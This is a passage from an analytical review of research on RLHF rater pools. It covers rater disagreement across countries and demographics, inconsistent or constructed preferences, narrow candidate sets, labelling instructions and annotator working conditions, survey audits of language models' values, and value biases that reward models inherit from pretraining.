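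A trust and safety specialist also rated each of the 350 conversations, and the raters' majority verdict differed from the specialist's on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the specialist considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The specialists worked in-house and wrote the guidelines for this kind of rating. A company that treated their verdicts as correct would have counted the majority of ordinary raters as wrong about a third of the time.

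Some conversations divided raters sharply by ethnicity. In one, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. There were only 23 Black and 25 White raters, but the history of lynching in the United States makes the difference easy to understand.

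Most conversations weren't like this. Across all 1,340 conversations, neither ethnicity nor gender made much difference to the ratings on its own. Some combinations of the two did, though in different directions. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to report a problem. Age had a clearer effect on its own.

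Homan and colleagues included ethnicity in their statistical models but not whether a rater lived in India or the United States, so their analysis doesn't measure how much country matters.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is a better test of how ratings differ between countries. In this study, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found English social media comments. The study grouped the countries into eight regions, such as Latin America and Western Europe, and had people from every region rate every comment.

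The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among raters from the same region, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between raters from one region and those from the others. Two North Americans were only slightly more likely to agree with each other than with someone from elsewhere, and in the region that includes China there was no difference. Agreement was low everywhere partly because the researchers chose many comments that were likely to divide people.

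The researchers also grouped participants by their moral views instead of their region, using a questionnaire about concerns such as care, loyalty and purity to sort them into six clusters. Agreement was 0.18 in the most united cluster, higher than in any region, but only 0.07 in the least united one.

Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a sexual orientation or transgender people. A comment blaming feminism for transgender athletes and students was offensive to majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries. Majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese regions did not find it offensive. If this split is real, "Western values" would describe it poorly, because North America and Western Europe were on opposite sides.

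The regional split on this comment may be due to chance, however. Each comment had only about four raters per region, and the researchers chose this one because it was among the most divisive of more than 4,500. If opinion on a comment were evenly divided in every region, each region's majority would be equally likely to fall on either side, and eight regions would split four against four 27% of the time. The finding that comments about social groups cause more disagreement is much more reliable than any one example because it is based on many comments.

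Region also affected which ratings the analysis could use. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese region. This is surprising because the comments were in English. Perhaps some raters were more willing than others to admit confusion, in which case some of the remaining labels are guesses.

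### What a rater's background predicts

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this mistake matters for predicting labels.

"The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation" trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 Americans would label comments for toxicity. The basic version had a separate component for each rater. A second version added components for groups, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, and a third used groups of the same sizes with randomly assigned members. For female raters, all three versions scored between 62.2 and 62.4 out of 100. Real groups were no more useful than random ones for any of the four characteristics tested (gender, age, education and sexual orientation).

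Demographic information could not easily improve the model's predictions in this test, because the model already had examples of each person's own labels. If a woman's past labels show that she is strict, knowing that she is a woman may add nothing, even if women are stricter on average.

A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), removed that advantage by testing models on people whose labels were not in the training data. The models predicted ratings of offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and chatbot safety. Adding raters' age, gender, race and education still barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

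Those four details did improve predictions somewhat for raters in the training data, but mostly for people with an unusual combination of them. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. An ID number for each rater worked much better than the demographic details, and adding the details to the ID brought no further gain. All the raters were again American, so neither study could show whether knowing a rater's country would improve predictions.

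Demographics also explain little of the variation in labels in other studies. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, a 2026 study of posts about US elections, found weak associations between raters' characteristics and their labels, about 0.07 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism in tweets, found that differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, leaving 8% for everything else, including demographics. Yet raters from Africa had far lower odds of labeling a tweet sexist than the comparison group did. A group can differ this much and still explain little of the total variation if it makes up a small share of the raters.

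The DICES ratings show why such percentages need careful interpretation. According to Homan and colleagues, the identities of the rater and the conversation account for 58.8% of the variation in safety ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raises this only to 60.4%. But a model that includes each rater's identity already captures most of the effect of that person's background. On their own, the added details account for about 28% of the variation. Much of that may come from the phase, which made the biggest difference to ratings, so the true share for demographics probably lies between the 1.6 points added to the first model and 28%.

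In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed D3CODE with country as one of the rater characteristics. They adjusted for some people rating everything more harshly than others, then looked for characteristics that still made a reliable difference. To check their results, they split the raters into two random halves. The only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves was how strongly a person believed in protecting others from harm. Country mattered only in combination with other characteristics, such as age and social status among Egyptians. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed a modest effect of country.

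A developer doesn't need to predict each rater, though, because in a large pool individual quirks tend to cancel out while differences between countries remain. Suppose 60% of people in one country prefer response a, and 60% of people in another prefer response b. Eleven raters from the first country would give b a majority by chance about 25% of the time, but 101 raters would do so only about 2% of the time. The larger pool is better for the first country, but it gives the second country the wrong response 98% of the time instead of 75%.

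So recruiting from one country still isn't safe, even though a rater's country only weakly predicts their labels. The weak link also means that results from a pool of 20 or 30 people depend heavily on which individuals the company happens to hire.

### Facts, writing and controversial advice

People sometimes disagree even about fairly factual questions. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their agreement was only 0.31 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and each had their own habits in using the labels. Culture seems unlikely to explain this, since how carefully a person reads probably matters more for factual questions than where they live.

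Raters from many countries may also agree on a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research showing that raters give too little weight to factual errors and favour answers that sound assertive. None of these studies compared countries on purely factual questions, so the reasons to expect agreement there are PRISM's survey and the fact that the correct answer is the same everywhere.

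For writing, the best evidence across languages comes from *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), in which people made more than 2,100 comparisons of story morals across 14 languages. Participants consistently preferred morals written by language models to those written by people. They also strongly preferred morals written for the story they were shown to morals written for a different story. Culture had some influence, but less than whether the moral fitted the story. Raters from many places seem able to recognize when one text is clearly better suited to its purpose.

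The evidence on tone is less certain. The American data on politeness suggest that individuals differ more than demographic groups do, but those data included no raters from other countries, and one would expect countries to differ most in manners.

A narrow pool of raters could do the most damage when AI systems give advice on controversial subjects, but the evidence is weakest there. In PRISM, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of whether God exists, and people still preferred different answers to the same question. But the regional rankings combined all kinds of conversation, so they don't show whether regions differed more on controversial subjects than on recipes or travel.

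HUMAINE helps little here because its participants mostly asked for information and sought personal advice in only about one conversation in ten. They declared a tie in 65% of comparisons between two models on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when picking an overall winner. Either the models behaved similarly or the conversations never tested their ethics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, offered them answers that reflected opposing values, and found substantial disagreement within every country. So a company that wants to know how people would advise the user with the ill parent can't assume that people in its own country agree with each other, let alone with people in other countries.

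## Tests of whether a label expresses the rater's values

A rater may give a label without having a settled view. She may also understand the criterion differently from other raters, dislike all the responses on offer, or pick the one she thinks the client wants. Studies of rater groups usually still treat her label as evidence of what she prefers, and the reward model learns from it as if it were a preference.

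### Answers with no opinion behind them

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, trace this finding to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers hardly predicted the later ones. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change a survey's results.

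Psychologists have studied a milder problem, in which people care about what they are judging but their answers depend on how they are asked. People work out these "constructed preferences" on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose one option over another and then score the rejected option higher.

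Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of whether a label expresses the rater's values. A company can show raters the same item again on another day, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the responses, or compare a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. Few preference datasets allow any of these checks, because they rarely include two judgments of the same thing by the same person.

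PRISM includes some repeat ratings by accident. The researchers found 44 cases in which a participant gave two scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

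The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, because more than one reasonable standard applied. For example, the answer about Kanye West could seem either balanced or evasive. Most of the rest looked like carelessness. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like, and seven of the eight involving factual questions. None of the other 18 cases, which involved opinions, contested values or creative tasks, was classed as a non-attitude.

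This pattern would be mildly reassuring if it held more widely. It would mean that raters answer without an opinion mainly where culture matters least, and waver on contested questions because they see more than one side. But only four of the cases concerned contested values, and the pattern follows partly from how the researchers defined a non-attitude. PRISM participants also rated up to four answers side by side, so a plain greeting may have scored low next to a livelier one and high next to a worse one.

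It is also unclear how common inconsistency is. In the main analysis, one person's ratings of two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. An appendix that counts many more pairs found such differences in 55%.

For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. They deliberately chose many borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent apart from wording. In about one case in six, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

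These swings sometimes cancel out across raters. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the group's averages were 48 and 49. In the reactor pair, 24% of raters had gaps that large, and the averages were 80 and 65. The wording shifted the group's average in that pair, and recruiting more raters would only give a more precise estimate of the shift.

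### What happens when a company drops inconsistent raters

A company might respond by removing the raters who seem least consistent. To see what this would do, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores

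A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme, while a ratio of about 1 means her scores vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset.

The paper's summary reports that filtering out inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points and flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Both numbers overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. The average for all raters lies midway between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

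To reach verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together, these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from. Removing the less consistent raters would then change 11% of the verdicts, still a lot for what might look like routine data cleaning.

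The ratio can also make a careful rater look random. Suppose five requests about privacy range from where a famous chief executive went to college to how to find a stranger's home address. One rater thinks all questions about other people's lives are dangerous and scores all five requests between 80 and 90. Another considers each request separately and gives scores from 0 to 100. The second rater's ratio is close to 1, so the filter would treat her as if she had answered at random, although she may have read the requests more carefully than the first. This problem is likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues spread requests of very different severity across its topics.

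The filter could therefore remove a point of view as well as noise. In this dataset, the people it removed were on average more permissive. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people gave lower harm ratings, but the filter apparently didn't remove these groups disproportionately. Ghafouri and colleagues found that sex, politics, education and a dozen other traits barely predicted a rater's inconsistency. Those traits didn't include nationality or first language, though, and someone rating in her third language might well react more to an unfamiliar phrase.

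Repeating identical questions is a fairer test, because a rater can hold an unusual view and still answer consistently. It is also cheap. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But the test would still count against a rater who answers differently each time because she can't weigh honesty against comfort in a message of condolence. If some values are incommensurable, as Graeber thought, her inconsistent answers accurately reflect her position. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend keeping constructed preferences but interpreting them with caution. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting raters this way produces a better reward model.

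### What raters take "helpful" to mean

Asking each rater the same question twice can't reveal that two raters understand it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will still pass a consistency test.

Raters who share a value can still give conflicting labels if they interpret the rating form differently. Suppose a user writes that her mother has just been diagnosed with dementia. Response A explains the illness, response B acknowledges the shock and asks how she is coping, and response C lists three things to arrange this week. Two raters both believe that someone in her position needs comfort before anything else, and both would rather receive B themselves. The first counts comfort as a kind of help and chooses B.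 The second assumes that "helpfulness" on the form means useful information and chooses A.

Researchers who design psychological tests call the missing property measurement invariance. A question has it if people with the same attitude are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(answer | attitude, group) = P(answer | attitude)

Suppose everyone in two countries would rather receive b than a, but 80% of people in the first country count comfort as help and so choose b, compared with 30% in the second. Everyone else chooses a. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, b would score about 1.4 points higher than a with labels from the first country and about 0.8 points lower with labels from the second. A company might conclude that people in the two cultures want different things and train a separate reward model for each. Users in the second country would then get an explanation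 of dementia, although all of them would prefer sympathy.

Researchers can look for such problems with differential item functioning analysis, in which they compare people from different groups who answer a set of related questions alike and check whether they still differ on one particular question. They can also interview raters about how they understood the criterion. The statistical method needs many answers from each person, so it does not work on isolated comparisons from anonymous raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not try it on preference data, so they give good reason to suspect that the meaning of "helpful" varies but do not measure how much.

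A company could ask raters which response is more informative, which is more comforting and which is easier to act on, instead of asking which is more "helpful". The labels would be easier to interpret, but someone would still have to decide how much each quality should count, and raters might disagree about what is comforting.

### What the candidate set leaves out

A rater can only choose from the candidate set, the responses that the company shows her. If all four condolence messages are secular, no label can reveal a preference for a religious one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study that found wide disagreement within each of five countries, examines how often this happens.

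The researchers, most of them at Meta, used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which give more weight to reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

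The survey covered 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as how to become a better public speaker or what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each came with four short responses. For most prompts, two responses leaned towards opposite ends of one of the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions and a third was balanced. The fourth was the default response of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

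The researchers scored each choice as 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival-oriented one, and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries the averages clustered around the middle but spread widely in every direction. The countries looked much alike, which is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain a good deal of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey. But that survey's questions cover God, abortion and national pride, and the researchers suspect that requests for travel tips and toasts reveal less of the difference between countries. So the study gives little support to the idea that people in different countries want different chatbots for everyday tasks.

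Next, the researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge where each response fell relative to the balanced one. In English, almost all the models scored on the secular-rational side of one dimension and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41% of the people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both dimensions.

That figure leaves out every choice of Llama's default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. An American who usually preferred the default is therefore scored only on the occasions when she chose something else. When the researchers included the default, people's scores moved towards self-expression, though many in every country still fell on the survival side.

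With the default left out, each score also rests on very few choices. Participants saw 20 prompts, of which about 14 concerned these two dimensions, or roughly seven for each. Without the default, a typical American has about three choices left per dimension. If everyone had picked at random among the other three responses, those three choices could come out in 27 ways, 17 of which average 0.5 or more. So 63% of people would reach the midpoint on a given dimension by chance, and 40% (0.63²) would do so on both. If the lowest model scores lay exactly at the midpoint, the models would "match" 40% of a population that had no values on these questions.

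People surely didn't choose at random, since Americans picked the default more than twice as often as chance would predict. Before the survey, the researchers had asked roughly 200 people in each country to write the answers they would have liked to receive, and the same two dimensions stood out in those answers. But some of the variation between individuals is probably noise. Checking whether a person's choices on half the prompts predict their choices on the other half would show how much of it is noise.

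The findings about candidate sets don't depend on whether a label expresses the rater's values. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, the set contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. These figures rose to 60% and 53% when they asked the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" all at once, so that each could differ from the others.

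One prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" In an ordinary set from GPT-4o, all four responses began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. A rater who thinks people should get on with their work and one who thinks they should take more breaks could have chosen only on phrasing. In the varied set, one response suggested talking through the task, another proposed starting with five minutes of it, and a third remarked that life isn't all about productivity. The two raters would probably have chosen different responses from this set. Agreement between raters on an ordinary candidate set may therefore show only that the responses were alike.

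The exact percentages are less certain than they look because the AI judge made mistakes. On responses that people had already labelled, it was right 80% to 84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% for the survival dimension. The models date from early 2025 or before, and all have successors. The pattern was also weaker in languages other than English. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival-oriented responses. For example, a small Llama model asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement when prompted in English, but when prompted in Hindi it stressed that Wikipedia is free and saves time.

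### What a model can learn from a narrow set

The researchers then tested whether the lack of variety affects training. They used the prompts from PRISM with three kinds of candidate set: ordinary responses from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and deliberately varied responses from Llama 3.3 alone. In place of human raters, an AI judge always chose the response closest to one particular value. The researchers trained models on these labels and had the judge compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. A result of 50% means that training changed nothing. These are the results for the smaller of two Llama models, trained with DPO:

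| Value the judge preferred | Ordinary set, one model | Ordinary set, 21 models | Varied set, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The judge acted as a perfectly consistent rater with a clear preference, such as one for traditional answers, and it labelled thousands of comparisons. When the candidate responses were ordinary, training on those labels still conveyed little or nothing of that preference. A company that recruited only devout traditionalists as raters and showed them ordinary responses might end up with much the same chatbot as before. Drawing the responses from 21 models instead of one helped only a little, because the models resembled each other.

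Errors by the judge matter less here because the same judge supplied the labels and scored the results. The experiment shows whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, but it doesn't show that human traditionalists would choose the same responses. The gains also varied with the method. Putting ten examples of preferred responses in the smaller model's prompt, without training, failed to produce survival-oriented answers even with varied sets.

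Varied sets are also limited by how a language model interprets "diverse values". If its traditional answers are caricatures, traditional raters may reject them in favour of a sensible secular one, and the company will wrongly conclude that these raters don't value tradition. Even among the varied sets, 40% contained no traditional response.

### Whose judgment the label records

Raters may not give their own opinion even when they hold firm views, understand the question and have a good range of responses. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of labelling. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own view, and the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply a view that someone else has written down, as moderators do when they enforce a social media company's rules.

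To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They asked the first group whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second group got detailed guidelines and had to say whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question but got only a short definition.

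The researchers corrected for lucky agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the group that gave personal views, two raters agreed on a post 74% of the time, but κ was only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 67% of the time. With detailed guidelines, agreement rose to 94% and κ to 0.78. With the short definition, κ was 0.15, and raters disagreed about much the same posts as the group that gave personal views.

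Raters were assigned to the groups at random, so the second group's agreement almost certainly came from the guidelines and not from more uniform values. High agreement among a company's raters may therefore reflect how well the company trained them. The result for the short definition also suggests that explaining "harmful" or "helpful" in a sentence or two will do little to give raters a common understanding.

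Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right, depending on what the data are for. They warn against leaving the choice open, since the resulting labels neither record people's opinions nor follow one rule consistently. OpenAI's and Anthropic's early preference data fell between the two approaches, because the companies relied on raters' own judgment but also screened or instructed them.

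Even when a company wants raters' own opinions, raters may not feel free to give them. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied an outsourcing firm in Argentina and three online platforms that employ workers in Venezuela. They read 210 sets of instructions, conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, and did some of the work themselves.

Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, described labelling hateful posts. The real posts were less simple than the examples in the instructions, so he had to interpret them, knowing that the client would mark his work as wrong if it disagreed. He said that the client would not regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful, whereas a Latino would. Someone who analysed his labels by country would have mistaken the client's view of the phrase for a Venezuelan's.

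Another client told workers, "We value your individual opinion", but warned in the same instructions that it would ban people who gave low-quality responses and not pay them. The workers had few other ways to earn a living and often no way to ask what "low quality" meant, so the safest response was to give the opinion the client probably held.

Workers tried to follow the client's view even when the client left the categories open. At the Argentine firm, workers labeling vehicles in video footage could choose the names themselves as long as they used "neutral" Spanish, so they debated which words the client would consider neutral. Managers there encouraged workers to think about what the client might want, and most workers said that when in doubt they went with the client's interpretation, since the client knew what the system was for.

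This is good evidence of how such pressure works, but it doesn't show how much it affects chatbots. Miceli and Posada did their fieldwork between 2019 and 2021, and most of the tasks involved labelling images and text. The task closest to preference labelling was comparing two lists of search suggestions. They also found many of the Venezuelan workers through online groups and personal contacts, so these workers may not be typical. But if raters for chatbots are in a similar position, hiring them in more countries would add nationalities to the rater pool without adding many values. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions may also push many raters' choices in the same direction, so that averaging would not remove the effect. So far, they have only proposed ways to test this.

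Community Alignment, the dataset that the Meta researchers collected after their survey, shows what a company can do about this problem. For the dataset, 3,603 people in the same five countries made more than 233,000 comparisons, mostly between deliberately varied responses. The researchers told raters to rely on their own opinion and ignore what "the company or others might value". Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so a single rejected task probably mattered less to them than it did to Gonzalo.

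The researchers still had to check the quality of the work, and they removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed. One check showed raters four responses, only one of which was relevant to the prompt. If the user wanted an essay for a school science project, the other three might be a joke, a recipe and help booking a Mediterranean cruise. Raters could pass this check whatever their values were. Another check required raters to explain some of their choices in writing, and auditors graded the explanations. Raters had to write these in English even when comparing responses in Hindi or Portuguese, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels may not represent people who don't speak English.

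## Audits of trained models, and which training stage their values come from

Most developers no longer publish who their raters are, but anyone can test the finished model. In a survey audit, researchers give a model questions that a large sample of people has already answered, and measure which groups' answers the model's answers are closest to. These audits find that models answer much more like some groups than others. This is what we would expect if narrow rater pools distort models, but raters are only one possible cause.

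### How a survey audit works

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) published an early and influential audit, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer and compared this with the answers of Americans in general and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

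Their measure takes account of how far apart two answers are. Suppose the options run from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("not at all"). The distance between a model and a group is the smallest average number of steps by which the model's answers would have to move to reproduce the group's. With N options, the score for a question is

agreement = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

If everyone in the group picks 1 and the model always picks 2, the distance is 1 and the score is 0.67. If the model always picks 4, the score is 0.

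On most topics, the models' answers matched the American public's views about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change match each other. Models trained on human feedback generally matched the public's views less closely than models trained only to predict text, and their answers leaned more towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

OpenAI's feedback-trained text-davinci-003 agreed less with both liberals and conservatives than davinci, which had no feedback training, and the drop was larger for conservatives. Davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683.

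Part of the drop may come from how the measure treats disagreement within a group. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, while one that answers at random scores 0.9, because its even split is closer to the group's. Text-davinci-003 tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

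This can happen without a narrow rater pool, because reinforcement learning magnifies small differences in score. Even if the raters were a perfect sample of a divided public, the model could end up giving one answer almost every time. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about comparing countries. Americans' answers in its data form two peaks, and a model has to spread its probability widely to match them. A low score for the United States may therefore partly reflect how much Americans disagree.

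Several other early audits, including *Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023), compared models with people around the world and found the models' answers closest to those of "WEIRD" populations (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern but questions the usual explanation, that the training data were mostly Western. If that were right, a model trained for Arabic speakers should move towards Arab values, but AceGPT, an Arabic model, didn't. The usual test consists of only ten questions in English, so the result may reflect the test as much as the models.

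### What audits find in 2026

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten recent models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They used 47 questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey, asked each model every question 20 times in English, and took its most common answer. For each person and question, they calculated

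score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

and averaged the results. The models agreed more with richer and better-educated people and with people in the more Western countries. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as 15 social characteristics put together, including income, education and religion. The two combined explained considerably more than either did alone.

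Country matters more here than in the studies of individual labels, where it predicted little. One reason may be that each person's score averages dozens of answers, so small national differences add up.

The scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.75, and GPT-5.5 was among the lowest, at 0.58. By this formula, two people who each picked at random from five options would score 0.68 on average, so GPT-5.5 apparently agreed with Europeans no more than a random answerer would. In 21 of the questions, the survey describes a person and asks how much that person is like you. A chatbot might answer "not like me at all" because it is a computer program, so the low score probably doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 has bizarre values.

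A company's home country did not predict its models' scores well. Two models from the French company Mistral scored 0.71 and 0.58, while GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 were only 0.03 apart. The researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model had always refused to answer. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the audit provides less evidence on some of the subjects where a narrow rater pool could matter most.

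Surveys elicit opinions directly, but users mostly see a model's values in its writing. *Lessons Without Borders?*, the study in which people preferred story morals written by AI, also tested how much those morals vary. The researchers translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. They collected 588 morals from people and asked seven models to write morals as native speakers from the same countries.

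Even among people, culture made only a small difference. Two people's morals for the same story scored about 0.42 on a measure of similarity in meaning when they wrote in different languages, and only 0.01 higher when they wrote in the same one. But the models' morals varied markedly less across languages than people's did and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values. For one Korean story, models wrote about love and sacrifice in several languages, while a German and a Dutch reader both wrote about fate.

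People may have preferred the models' morals partly because those values are so widely shared. If so, a model trained on the choices of a rater who always picked the better moral would still lose the variety that a group of readers would produce. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found similar uniformity when models answered on behalf of different countries, with answers clustering near the middle of nearly all six cultural scales.

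Language matters more when models write about politics. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, a model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A program learned to distinguish that model's arguments for the position from its arguments against, then located the neutral passages between them. This let the researchers test whether a model's neutral passages shifted when it switched languages, such as from English to Thai, without having to define neutrality.

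The position of the neutral passages did shift. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic differences, topic for 26% and choice of model for 12%. But systematic differences made up only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, in response to differently worded requests. Language therefore explained about 7% of the total variation, and choice of model between 1% and 2%.

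The pattern was similar across models from nine developers, and no language leaned the same way on every topic. The pattern matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance, so models probably don't simply adopt the values of the people who speak each language. Some of the effect may come from translation, because all the models received the same translated phrases. Replacing one word with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model.

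### Comparing a model before and after training

An audit of a finished model can't show which stage of training produced its answers. Some developers of open models publish versions of the same model saved at different stages, and researchers can audit these to narrow down the source.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared four chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral before and after alignment training (the stages after pretraining). They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before alignment, Llama 2's answers agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans, but afterwards they agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. The gap in favour of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanians, and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to Chinese people. The other models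 changed in much the same way. Agreement with Germans and Australians didn't change significantly relative to agreement with Americans.

So something in alignment training moved these models slightly towards American opinion. The shift is harder to attribute to human raters, because GPT-4 supplied the preference judgments for three of the four models. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preference labels, and Meta hadn't released the version from just before that stage. The study therefore can't separate the effect of those labels from that of the example answers Llama 2 Chat learned to imitate.

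### What pretraining leaves in a reward model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it already has tendencies before it is trained on any labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever.

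An earlier study by members of the team compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "freedom". The new study found the same contrast more generally, with Llama-based models favouring words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based models favouring words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying Llama and Gemma language models showed this difference even before any instruction tuning.

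The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical labels. The gap narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons. It took roughly 100,000 or more to largely remove the difference between Gemma and Llama, and even then both still differed from a third model family, Qwen. Two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed strikingly, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

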